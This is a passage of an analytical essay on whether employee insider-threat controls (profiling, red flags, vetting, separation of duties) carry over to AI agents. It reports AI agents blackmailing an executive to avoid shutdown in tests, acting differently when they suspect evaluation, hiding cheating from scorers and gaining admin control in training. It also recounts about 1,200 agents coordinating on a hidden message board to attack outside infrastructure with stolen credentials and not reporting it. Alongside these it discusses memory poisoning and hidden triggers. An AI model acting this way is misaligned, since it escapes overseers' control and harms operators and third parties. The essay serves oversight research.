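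The last assumption, that a new user brings new habits, probably fails most badly for AI agents. When an attacker subverts an agent with planted instructions, the same model keeps working with the same tools and in much the same style, but for a different purpose. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Chu writes that neither the corruption nor the later use of the corrupted memory need produce a detectable anomaly. That is a strong claim, since the agent must eventually do something harmful, but the harmful act may be as ordinary as sending a routine report to one extra recipient.

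Researchers know little about how often monitors would catch such delayed attacks. No benchmark in the 116 papers Chu surveyed tested attacks that build up over several sessions or sit in a model's weights.

### Misaligned from the first day

A behavioural profile detects changes in behaviour, but an agent that was misaligned when it started work may never change. Suppose a feature averages μ₀ for honest work and μ₁ for the misaligned agent. An employee who turns against the firm moves from a baseline of μ₀ to μ₁, so the expected deviation is μ₁ − μ₀. The agent's baseline is already μ₁, so its expected deviation is μ₁ − μ₁ = 0, and observing it for longer only makes the estimate of that baseline more precise.

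Suppose an agent has sent an outside address a copy of every customer file it has opened since its operator deployed it. The copying is part of its profile, so the detector is more likely to raise an alarm if the copying stops than if it continues.

Schonlau and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. The Uniqueness detector was especially sensitive to contaminated training data, because a rare command no longer looked new if a masquerader had used it during training. They could at least assume that each user's first 5,000 commands were clean. An organisation that deploys an agent has no comparable reason to trust the agent's first weeks of work unless it has tested the agent thoroughly beforehand.

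*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that misaligned models working in government agencies can pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff. This may be true of the damage, but if a model has no honest period on record, a detector has less to compare its behaviour against.

Comparing an agent with other agents helps only if they don't share its fault, and copies of the same model probably do. A different model doing the same job is a better reference, but it could have similar faults if it was trained on similar data, and it will also differ in many harmless ways. A written description of what the job requires avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how any agent has behaved.

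An agent with a hidden trigger is a partial exception. If someone tampered with its training so that it misbehaves only when it encounters a certain phrase, it can build up an honest record until the phrase appears and its behaviour changes. The monitor may then have only one action in which to detect the change.

### Detectors trained on employees

Despite these problems, Bipin Rimal reports that detectors built for employees work well on agents. He converted employees' activity logs and agents' execution records into the same set of behavioural features and tried three kinds of detector in five domains. One was an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if few splits separate it from the rest. Trained on 329,000 user-days of insider-threat data, it kept 97% of its detection power on agents' records. On benchmarks in which agents call tools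 through a common protocol, the transferred detectors had 104.8% of the detection power of detectors trained on that domain.

Retention is a relative measure, so a weak detector can also retain 97% of its performance. Rimal reports other results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. If retention is a ratio of two AUCs, a detector that scores 0.80 in its original setting and retains 97% scores about 0.78 in a new one. On that measure, a detector that did no better than guessing in the new setting would still retain 63%, so 97% is less impressive than it sounds.

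The result is also surprising because *Rising From the Ashes* observes that a detector trained on one company's users seldom works at another company without adjustment, and employees at two firms presumably differ less from each other than from software agents. Artificial data may partly explain the result, since simulated offenders may stand out from their simulated colleagues more clearly than real offenders do from theirs. Rimal's 329,000 user-days probably come from the CERT dataset, a simulation of a company's employees that is the standard source of insider-threat data, because labelled records of real offenders on that scale are very scarce. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a rival synthetic benchmark, criticises CERT for being static, for predating language models and for lacking scenarios that require correlating different kinds of records.

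Rimal's own results are a reason for caution about synthetic data. In tests on invented agent profiles, the detectors seemed unable to detect tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose. Their AUC was about 0.52, hardly better than guessing. On 500 agent runs from a benchmark called ATBench, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.94. Rimal concluded that the apparent failure was an artefact of the circular method used to generate the synthetic data.

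He still maintains that detectors built for employees keep their blind spots when applied to agents. There is good reason to expect this, because a detector that looks for deviations can't find a misaligned agent whose record is consistent, whatever data the detector was trained on. But tool misuse is no longer a good example of such a blind spot. The experiments also don't show how these detectors would perform on a working company's agents, because the harmful behaviour in benchmark runs was selected from what somebody already knew to look for.

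### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis approached the matter from the opposite direction and asked whether behaviour can even distinguish an agent from ordinary software. They divide what a monitor can observe about a program p into behaviour β(p), such as which processes it starts and when it connects to the network, and identity ι(p), such as the names of the program and of the service it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if their behaviour is the same and their identities differ. For any detector f that uses behaviour alone,

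β(a) = β(b) implies f(β(a)) = f(β(b)).

If an agent and an ordinary script look the same to a detector, it must either miss the agent or flag the script. This is trivially true, but such pairs turn out to be easy to make. In one pair made for an experiment, both versions ran the same program, which kept a connection open and sent commands to the computer. The agent version contacted Anthropic's model service, and the other contacted a public index of Python software.

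The researchers ran 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads five times on one Windows computer. Three of the workloads were twins. Two behavioural rules flagged programs that held an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell, with the narrower rule covering only interpreters, such as Python. The researchers' own program, Agent Detector, also used the identity of the service at the other end of the connection. The counts below show what each detector flagged in most of the five runs.

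| Detector | Agents flagged, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rule, interpreters only | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. On the same computer, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop.

Agent Detector's perfect result overstates how well it works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected two of its rules after seeing its mistakes on the same test, and two of the agents appeared in only three of the five runs. The program also scanned for agents within seconds of their starting. Some model providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, and the program could identify those providers for only one to five minutes after the computer had looked up their names. An hourly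 scan would usually miss a long-running agent that used one of these providers, and it would also miss an agent that ran for five seconds between scans.

The artificial agents contacted the model services with an invalid key, so no model directed their actions, and a fixed script sent harmless commands instead. Real agents vary more, and Canale and Soulis accept that a richer detector might distinguish them from real automation, for example by the way a model's answer arrives piece by piece. Their experiment still shows that two simple, plausible rules fail.

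Hostile agents are a harder case than the one tested. Suppose two agents run on the same model, with the same permissions, and copy the same folder to the same storage service. One is making a backup that its operator requested. The other is following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, and the attacker can read that storage. Both the identity and the behaviour are the same, so knowing which program contacted which service doesn't distinguish the two agents. A monitor would have to know what the operator had asked for.

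### Narrow tasks and separate identities

Defenders of profiling can reply that agents should be easier to profile than people if each has a narrow job. An agent that processes invoices might read one mailbox, look up suppliers in one database and write to one ledger. Unlike an employee, it doesn't use its account for personal browsing. Its operator can also run it a thousand times on test invoices before deployment, so monitors have a long baseline on its first day.

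Use of a new tool can be much stronger evidence of a hostile session when the agent has a narrow job. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of hostile sessions use a tool the agent has never used before. If only 0.1% of the invoice agent's honest sessions do so, the likelihood ratio is 300. For a general-purpose coding agent that uses a new tool in 20% of honest sessions, the ratio is 1.5.

The July attacks offer some support for this reply. The alert that finally made OpenAI stop its test concerned a package server, which has a narrow job. But the agents were doing open-ended hacking exercises, so any profile of their normal work would have been broad. The agents that organisations most want to monitor also tend to have broad permissions and varied work. Even an agent with a narrow job can do harm without leaving its routine, for example by paying a forged invoice in the usual way.

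Companies have begun to sell products that profile agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Exabeam, a security company, extended its Agent Behavior Analytics product in April to cover activity in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. A profile is useful only if each action can be attributed to the right agent. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes a common format in which each event carries a digital signature tied to the identity of the agent that produced it. The proposal also covers exchanging baselines and peer groups between systems and revoking an agent's identity. It is an individual's draft, not an agreed standard.

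Giving each agent its own identity would make the assumption of one user per account hold again. An accountant's profile would describe only the accountant, and her agent's actions would appear under the agent's own name. Investigators could also cut off one agent without disabling every other program that used the same password. But a signature can't show why an agent acted, and a subverted agent's signatures are as valid as any other agent's.

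It isn't obvious what should count as one agent. An identity for each instance would have almost no history, and an identity for each model would lump unrelated jobs together. The log could instead record the model version, role, task and instance with every event. A monitor could then compare an instance with others on the same task and, after an update, the new version with the old.

Task-scoped permissions go further, because they depend on the job and not on the agent's past behaviour. The operator gives the invoice agent access to one mailbox and one ledger for the twenty minutes that the job should take. If the agent tries to open the payroll database, the system refuses and records the attempt. This works on the agent's first day, even if the agent has been misaligned from the start. It also makes a stolen credential much less useful after the twenty minutes.

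The limits are hard to set. If they are too tight, honest agents will run into them constantly, and refused requests will become weak evidence of hostility. If agents can request extra permissions and a tired employee approves everything, the limits will restrict very little. They also don't prevent harm within the task, such as the forged invoice or the backup that an attacker can read.

How useful masquerade detection remains depends largely on how an organisation assigns its accounts. It still works on a person's account if the organisation's agents have their own accounts, because an intruder's agent is unlikely to behave like the account's owner. For an agent with a narrow job, the profile needs much tighter thresholds than a person's and a new baseline after every update. For a general-purpose agent, comparing its behaviour with its past loses most of its value, and operators will have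 to judge its actions against the task they gave it.

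## Motive, stress and warning signs at work

An employee who plans to steal from her firm may do nothing unusual on its computers until the day of the theft. Insider-threat programmes therefore also look for debts, grievances, heavy drinking or a bad performance review. They assume that people harm their employers for reasons that someone could have noticed.

### Cressey's embezzlers

The best-known account of those reasons comes from the criminologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers in the 1940s. AGA's *The Fraud Triangle* quotes his hypothesis that trusted people betray that trust when they have a financial problem they feel unable to share, realise they can secretly solve it by abusing their position, and justify the act in a way that lets them still think of themselves as trustworthy. For example, a bookkeeper might hide gambling debts from her family, notice that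 nobody else checks the accounts, and tell herself that she is only borrowing. Auditors call the three elements pressure, opportunity and rationalisation.

The triangle became part of US auditing standards after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Moore and Pope (2026), in *The Political Dimension in White Collar Crime and Financial Crises*, cite a review in which 27 of 33 studies supported all three elements. This support is limited because researchers mostly use the triangle to explain past frauds. Moore and Pope consider its value for prediction still very much in question. Convicted embezzlers can usually name a pressure and an excuse, but so can many people who never steal. Lokanan (2015), in *Challenges to the fraud triangle*, argues that it isn't an adequate tool for detecting fraud, partly because it attributes fraud to the individual's morals and neglects the wider society.

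Opportunity is the most useful of the three elements because an employer can see and change who has access to what. Pressure and rationalisation are largely in the employee's mind, so they are harder to see or change.

### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), describe how a troubled employee becomes a threat to their organisation. The path starts with a predisposition, such as a psychiatric disorder, a history of breaking rules or ties to an adversary. The employee then comes under stress, such as from a bereavement, debt or a demotion. They begin to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation ignores the behaviour or handles it badly. The risk of a hostile act grows as these factors accumulate, but a good intervention can still prevent one.

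Shaw and Sellers draw on several studies of offenders. In one, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had problems with alcohol. In another, 92% of insiders had had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. In a study of attacks on computer systems, 80% of the offenders had already come to their organisation's attention, for example for lateness or arguments.

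The organisation's response can also make things worse. Shaw and Sellers report that in one study, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage of critical-infrastructure information systems. One company fired its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he hacked the company. He said his motive was the humiliating way security staff had treated him.

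All these percentages describe people who did harm. To use the 92% as a signal, an analyst would need to know how many honest colleagues had a bad experience at work over the same period. Over several years, that could be nearly all of them. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever attack. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Defense Department, calls the critical path a descriptive framework, not a predictive model, in its preface.

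### Red flags among caught fraudsters

The largest collection of such warning signs comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest *Report to the Nations*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Investigators had seen at least one of 20 behavioural red flags in 84% of the offenders. The table lists the eight most common flags, with a judgement of what might correspond to each in an AI agent.

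| Red flag | Share of offenders | Nearest equivalent in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Living beyond one's means | 39% | None |
| Financial difficulties | 29% | None |
| Unusually close ties to a supplier or customer | 17% | Decisions that keep favouring one supplier |
| Unwillingness to share duties | 12% | Keeping staff or other agents away from a task |
| Irritability or defensiveness | 11% | Tone of messages, which a prompt can change |
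| Bullying or intimidation | 11% | Threats in messages |
| "Wheeler-dealer" attitude | 9% | None that is obvious |
| Divorce or family problems | 9% | None |

Before or during the fraud, 45% of offenders had job-related trouble, most often a poor evaluation, fear of losing the job, or being denied a raise or promotion.

ACFE asked each investigator about the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025. It kept only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The sample therefore leaves out fraudsters whom nobody caught, and they may have been less likely to spend conspicuously or clash with colleagues. The investigators also knew who was guilty when they answered, which may have made an expensive holiday look more suspicious than it did at the time.

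There is no comparison group of honest employees either, so the survey can't give a likelihood ratio. If 20% of honest staff appear to live beyond their means, the ratio for that flag is about 2. The figure of 84% is even harder to interpret, because a list of 20 flags gives everyone many chances to match one. Suppose that each flag applies to 5% of honest employees, independently of the others. The share of honest employees with at least one is then

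1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and the ratio is only 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.3. Particular combinations of flags could be much stronger evidence, but the survey doesn't show how often honest people have them.

### Vetting, polygraphs and punishment

Employers also try to keep dangerous people out. In the ACFE cases, they had checked the backgrounds of 64% of the offenders before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing. Only 4% of offenders had a previous fraud conviction for a check to find. These figures don't show how often vetting works, because an applicant rejected after a check has no chance to defraud that employer and so isn't counted.

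Psychological screening looks for the predispositions themselves. Baweja and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and concluded that it was too early to screen every Defense Department applicant. Screening is expensive, and applicants who want the job are likely to misrepresent themselves. Baweja and colleagues recommended starting with the most sensitive posts and using tests with built-in scales that detect dishonest answers. They also advised reassessing people when there is cause, since a person's risk changes after hiring.

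The polygraph is meant to detect lies by recording bodily responses during questioning. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the evidence for its accuracy scanty and weak. When an examiner asks about a specific incident, the test can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". In screening, where the examiner doesn't know what the employee might be hiding, the test is almost certainly less accurate. People can also learn to alter the responses it measures.

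*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), a statement by the chair of the committee behind that report, gives an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A test that caught eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees. A stricter threshold that failed only about 40 innocent employees would catch two of the spies. The likelihood ratios are roughly 5 and 50, both too low to identify spies reliably when only one employee in a thousand is a spy.

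The dispute over accuracy has continued. According to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), supporters of the polygraph say current research shows it is at least 90% accurate. A test that was right about 90% of both spies and honest staff would catch nine of Fienberg's ten spies and fail 999 innocent people. Even so, a former vetting official writes in Defense One (2025) that polygraphs remain central to security clearances at many US agencies.

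One reason to keep using an inaccurate polygraph test is that fear of the result may lead people who believe in it to confess or decide not to offend. The National Research Council found indirect support for this, but no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one.

Punishment is supposed to deter in the same way. In the simplest model, a person holds back from an offence if

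p × S > G

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, S is the cost of the punishment and G is the gain. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much better evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters people than that harsher sentences do. ACFE's figures show what happens after fraudsters are caught. Employers dismissed 68% of them and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, so about 39% of the cases ended in one. The figures can't show p, because nobody knows how many frauds went undiscovered.

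### An employee without a private life

An AI agent has no debts, family or career, so most of what an insider-threat programme watches for in an employee's life does not exist. It also has no criminal convictions for a background check to find and no pulse for a polygraph to measure. Researchers are instead trying to detect lies from a model's internal activity.

Cressey's element of opportunity applies most directly to AI agents, since an agent with access to the ledger can misuse it as a bookkeeper can. Cressey thought embezzlers needed a rationalisation to preserve their view of themselves. An agent may write a justification before it breaks a rule, but it isn't clear that it needs one. The closest thing to pressure is probably a goal that the agent can't reach by permitted means.

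The threat of prison does not deter an agent, and shutting down one instance may do little to stop others from continuing. Retraining can change how the model behaves, but that is closer to replacing an offender than to deterring one. Agents do seem to respond to the prospect of losing a score, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the scoring software. Penalties may therefore teach agents to hide offences as well as to avoid them.

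Agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect, because employers can read almost everything an agent writes at work. Shaw and Sellers describe how privacy rules, poor communication between departments and colleagues' reluctance to report someone keep managers from learning about worrying behaviour, but few of these obstacles apply to an agent's transcript.

Some personnel controls also work for reasons that have little to do with motive. Refusing to take holidays is a red flag for fraud, with a median loss of $250,000 in the ACFE cases, and some employers make holidays compulsory so that a stand-in might notice something wrong. The red flag is no use for agents, which never take holidays, but an operator can give an agent's work to a different model for a week and compare the results. This is much easier than arranging cover for an employee on leave.

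In the RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer argue on similar grounds for extending personnel security to AI, which their definition of an insider already covers. They would apply three groups of measures. Pre-trust measures, such as vetting, come before the organisation grants access, and in-trust measures, such as continuous monitoring, come afterwards. The third group, foundations such as governance and risk management, supports both.

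This is a good argument for borrowing the structure of personnel security, but not its warning signs. Martin and Mercer say that many of the field's practices have little solid evidence behind them, and that early signs of an AI insider are even harder to identify than those of a human one. An organisation that followed their advice would know when to check an agent, but would still have to work out what to check for.

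The old warning signs are still useful for monitoring the people who use agents. If an employee in debt tells an agent to copy the customer database, her debt is as relevant as if she had copied it herself.

### Do blocked tasks act like stress?

The closest thing an agent has to a stressor may be a task it can't complete. The agents on OpenAI's message board mostly discussed ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved. In an earlier episode, on 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. The task relied on files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to make the package server fetch outside material for it.

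Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were never solved. We can estimate a rough likelihood ratio from this if we assume that OpenAI spread its runs evenly over the tasks and that each agent on the board discussed its own task. In that case, 93% of the board's users were working on a never-solved task, compared with about 22% of the other agents, which gives a ratio of about 4. Knowing that a run's task was never solved could help a monitor decide which runs to look at first, but an alarm based on it would be useless because it would go off for more than a fifth of the runs in the test.

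It is less clear that being stuck made the agents misbehave. An agent that solves its task has no reason to ask others for help, so most posts on a message board would probably be about unsolved tasks even if every agent were equally willing to break rules.

Agents with more reasoning effort, meaning a larger allowance of text for working on a problem, could also be more likely to join the board, but longer runs would produce this pattern without any change in the agent. If an agent has a constant chance h of probing its sandbox in each hour, its chance of doing so at least once in t hours is

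1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

If an agent has a constant 1% chance of misbehaving in each hour, the chance that it misbehaves at least once is 2% in a two-hour run and 21% in a 24-hour run. A rise in the hourly chance itself after repeated failures would be evidence of something like stress.

Training is another possible cause. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to gain control of the machine, and changed the time, for which it was rewarded. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the July attack. An agent that uses forbidden tools when blocked may simply be repeating what has worked before. Messages from other agents may have added to the effect, and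 OpenAI lists them among the causes, along with impossible tasks and persistence.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by giving agents pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a necessary file is available, with the same time limit and no message board. If the agents without the file probed their sandbox more often per hour, the obstacle itself would be contributing to the probing. OpenAI's figures can't settle this because they come from reviewing runs it had already carried out.

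A warning sign can be useful even if it doesn't cause the harm. A monitor can track how many times an agent has failed at the same obstacle and how long ago it last made progress, which is easier than measuring an employee's resentment. The thresholds for an alert would have to be based on honest agents doing similar work. These measures would probably miss an agent that can do harm without meeting an obstacle, such as one following an attacker's instructions to forward customer files it is already allowed to open.

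Operators can also remove the stressor by ending a run that is making no progress, or by letting the agent report, without penalty, that a task is impossible. Agents might then give up too early on tasks that are hard but possible, and OpenAI values persistence on such tasks.

### Tests before deployment

The counterpart to vetting is testing a model's behaviour before giving it access. An employer can't put an applicant through the same temptation ten thousand times, but a developer can do that to a model, and the result applies to every copy with the same weights. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour under the same conditions is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean runs therefore put the rate below about 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 incidents a month if the model runs a million times a month.

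Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, as agents that could read and send email. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the agent's goal and the company's, the models did not misbehave. The threat and the conflict look much like the stressors on Shaw and Sellers's path, and an operator can control both. But Anthropic had deliberately left the agent few other ways to protect its goal, and knew of no such blackmail in real use. Developers have since replaced those models.

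The study also measured whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In one version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the scenario was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A low score may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test, much as a job applicant may give the answers an employer wants. Models can also behave better when they believe a situation is real, as when one of Anthropic's models in the 2026 incidents stopped attacking a machine after realising that the machine was real.

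Results also depend heavily on the software around the model. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily models attack infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym, which had measured only what they were able to do. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. A model that passes the test in that harness may therefore behave far worse in a research environment without it.

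Little is known about how well such tests predict a model's behavior in deployment. No published study seems to follow many models from testing into deployment and count how often those with bad scores caused real harm and those with good scores did not. The National Research Council objected to polygraphs for job applicants on similar grounds, having found no tested theory linking past conduct, such as drug use, to future conduct of a different kind, such as leaking secrets. Likewise, a model's blackmail in a test set at an invented company may not predict theft from a real one.

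For now, tests are probably more useful for comparing two versions of a model in the same harness than for certifying that either is safe. Operators who rely on tests should repeat them whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, and keep monitoring agents that pass. On an agent's own account, debts, grievances and fear of punishment are no longer useful warning signs. Repeated failure at a blocked task may partly replace them, once someone has measured how often honest agents fail in the same way.

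## The cost of conspiring with others

Employers try to spot who might turn hostile, and they also arrange work so that one hostile employee can't do much alone. A bookkeeper who wants to pay a fake supplier may need help from whoever approves payments, and asking is dangerous.

An employee who needs an approver's help to commit fraud can't sound him out without revealing part of her plan. If he refuses, he still knows what she has in mind. If he agrees, he will want a share of the money, and each of them can later report the other in return for lighter punishment. They also have to keep the secret from colleagues, customers and families for as long as the fraud lasts.

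### Controls that force people to conspire

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive process alone. For example, one employee adds suppliers, another approves invoices and a third releases payments. The two-person rule is stricter because it requires two authorised people to take part in the same act, such as opening a bank vault that needs two keyholders. Software teams use a looser version of this rule when they require a second programmer to approve each code change.

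Suppose that a dishonest first employee starts a fraudulent payment with probability q, and that r is the probability that the second approves it once the first has done so. The payment goes through with probability

q × r

If there is a 1% chance that one employee is dishonest and a 1% chance that a second would go along, requiring both to approve an action cuts the risk of abuse from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the second employee's honesty is unrelated to the first's. If they are close friends and the chance that the second would go along is 50%, the risk is 1 in 200.

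Compulsory holidays work in a similar way, because an employee with something to hide must either recruit the stand-in or hope the stand-in notices nothing. Among the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey, the median loss was $65,000 at organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays and $128,000 at those without. The frauds also lasted a median of 8 months instead of 12. But all 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses. Well-run organisations probably have more controls of every kind, so we can't attribute the whole difference to job rotation or compulsory holidays.

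### Tips and accomplices

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Automated monitoring of transactions or other data exposed about 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers sent most of the others. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly 0.43 × 0.55 = 24% of all the frauds. An organisation that replaces its accounts department with AI agents could lose many of those employee tips, though suppliers would still report unpaid bills.

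Training seems to help less than the survey's headline suggests. ACFE says that employees with fraud-awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received it and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees. Allowing for that, the ratio is closer to

(0.71 ÷ 0.67) ÷ (0.29 ÷ 0.33) ≈ 1.2

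assuming that the organisations with and without training had similar numbers of staff.

Many fraudsters find accomplices despite the danger, and the frauds they commit together are larger.

| Number of culprits | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE explains part of the difference by noting that accomplices can get past controls that would stop one person. Large thefts may also need more people. The survey favours large cases, so it probably overstates how often fraud in general involves accomplices.

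### How exposure grows with numbers

If each of N conspirators independently talks with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each member independently has a 1% chance of exposing a conspiracy, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of exposure and a group of 100 has about a 63% chance. Each new member adds a risk that the others can do little to reduce.

The physicist David Robert Grimes applied similar reasoning to famous conspiracy theories in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He treated leaks as random events, with p as each person's yearly chance of causing one. The probability of exposure within t years is then

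1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

"On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs" (Grimes, 2016) uses three exposed conspiracies to estimate that each conspirator has about a four-in-a-million chance per year of revealing the secret. At that rate, a conspiracy of 2,500 people would have a 5% chance of exposure within five years. A faked Moon landing involving some 411,000 people would have a 95% chance of exposure in under four years.

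Critics object that a sample of exposed conspiracies can't show how often conspiracies stay secret, so the estimate of p may be too high. But if Grimes counted people who worked for an organisation without knowing its secret, he spread the leaks over too many potential leakers, which would make p too low. His figures are therefore a poor guide to how long a particular secret will last. The finding that leaks become more likely as N grows is more robust, as long as people decide independently whether to talk.

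Copies of one model may not do that. If 100 instances with the same weights, instructions and information all reach the same decision, then either all of them talk or none does, and the probability of exposure stays at 1%. Real instances fall somewhere in between, because their tasks differ and models choose their words partly at random. A crude way to represent this is to let c be the probability that all the instances decide alike, and to assume that they otherwise decide independently:

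exposure = c × p + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

| Conspirators, with p = 1% | Independent (c = 0) | Mostly alike (c = 0.9) | Identical (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 7% | 1% |
| 1,200 | Over 99.99% | 11% | 1% |

The last column is alarming if p is small, but the same correlation would help defenders if p were large. If a model reliably reported wrongdoing, every copy would do so, and a conspiracy among its instances would fail at once. An employer has to hope that at least one person in a group of human conspirators will report the others, but copies of one model may all report or all stay silent.

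### How 1,200 agents came to cooperate

The best evidence on whether agents talk to each other comes from the message board behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues trace the board to one of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's hacking test. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that others were using the same package server. On the evening of 8 July, it created a directory on that server and named it with a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

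About 1,200 agents had used the board by the end of 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. The first agent found partners with almost no effort. It did not have to work out which agents it could trust, and none of those that replied asked for a share of anything.

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the board at the time of the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it started. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. This rate can't be generalized to all instances, because the board's users were at most about 6% of the agents that OpenAI had started, and they had already shown some willingness to go outside their instructions by reading and posting there.

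Common interest explains much of the cooperation. Agents with impossible tasks wanted to fool the software they thought would score them, and any trick that worked for one would probably work for all. The investigators had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It classified 97 as wanting the scorer's source code, access to it or information about it; 25 as following an assignment or dividing up the work; and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

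Some agents went further than common interest would explain. They took part in experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to give it up, and others pressed it to go ahead. It eventually agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to nil. Many of these agents believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so the sacrifice seems smaller than it first appears. But others shared discoveries that could not help their own task, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to free-ride on the work of others. Agents rarely made explicit offers to exchange help for help.

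It isn't clear why the agents were ready to help. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and an agent that finds an assignment on a message board may treat it as an instruction. If so, training agents to collaborate well also makes them easy to recruit. Whether that happened here was outside the investigation's scope.

### Objections that stayed on the board

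Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One carried on after writing, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", an excuse that a human employee might also use.

A few agents held back. One found another's malicious files on Hugging Face, concluded that this was an attack and stayed out of it. A second had obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided to do neither, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset from a hacked account. An agent called 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the email was never sent. But 38148c also found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

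Almost none of these doubts led an agent to consider alerting a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling people what other agents were doing. They found between three and six, and none of those agents raised an alert. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. In one case, an agent found an exposed private key and called for urgent containment, but it posted the warning on the message board that the conspirators were using.

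The silence would be astonishing in a group of people. If each of 1,200 people independently had a 1% chance of telling someone, the probability that nobody did would be

0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 in a million

If the 1,200 agents had been independent, the absence of reports would put the true reporting rate below about 0.25% (3 ÷ 1,200, by the rule of three). But they were not independent, because about 95% of those in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI model and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,200 results may be closer to two observations than to 1,200, so they are weak evidence of what a different model would do, or even what the same models would do with different instructions.

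Having no one to tell also matters. One agent that noticed a serious breach asked itself whether it could notify someone and answered, "No user." People report more often than these agents did, partly because organisations make reporting easy. In ACFE's survey, organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without one. Nobody knows what the July agents would have done if their instructions had named a channel for reporting other agents. OpenAI could find out by repeating the exercise in a properly sealed environment and giving half of the agents such a channel.

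The count of three to six also depends on the model that read the transcripts. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol because there was too much text for people to read. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's deceptive code submission was malicious. They saw no sign that it lied, but they could not rule this out. Separation of duties is supposed to prevent audits by anyone who may sympathise with the suspects, and this auditor was also the same model as some of them.

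### Do models protect one another?

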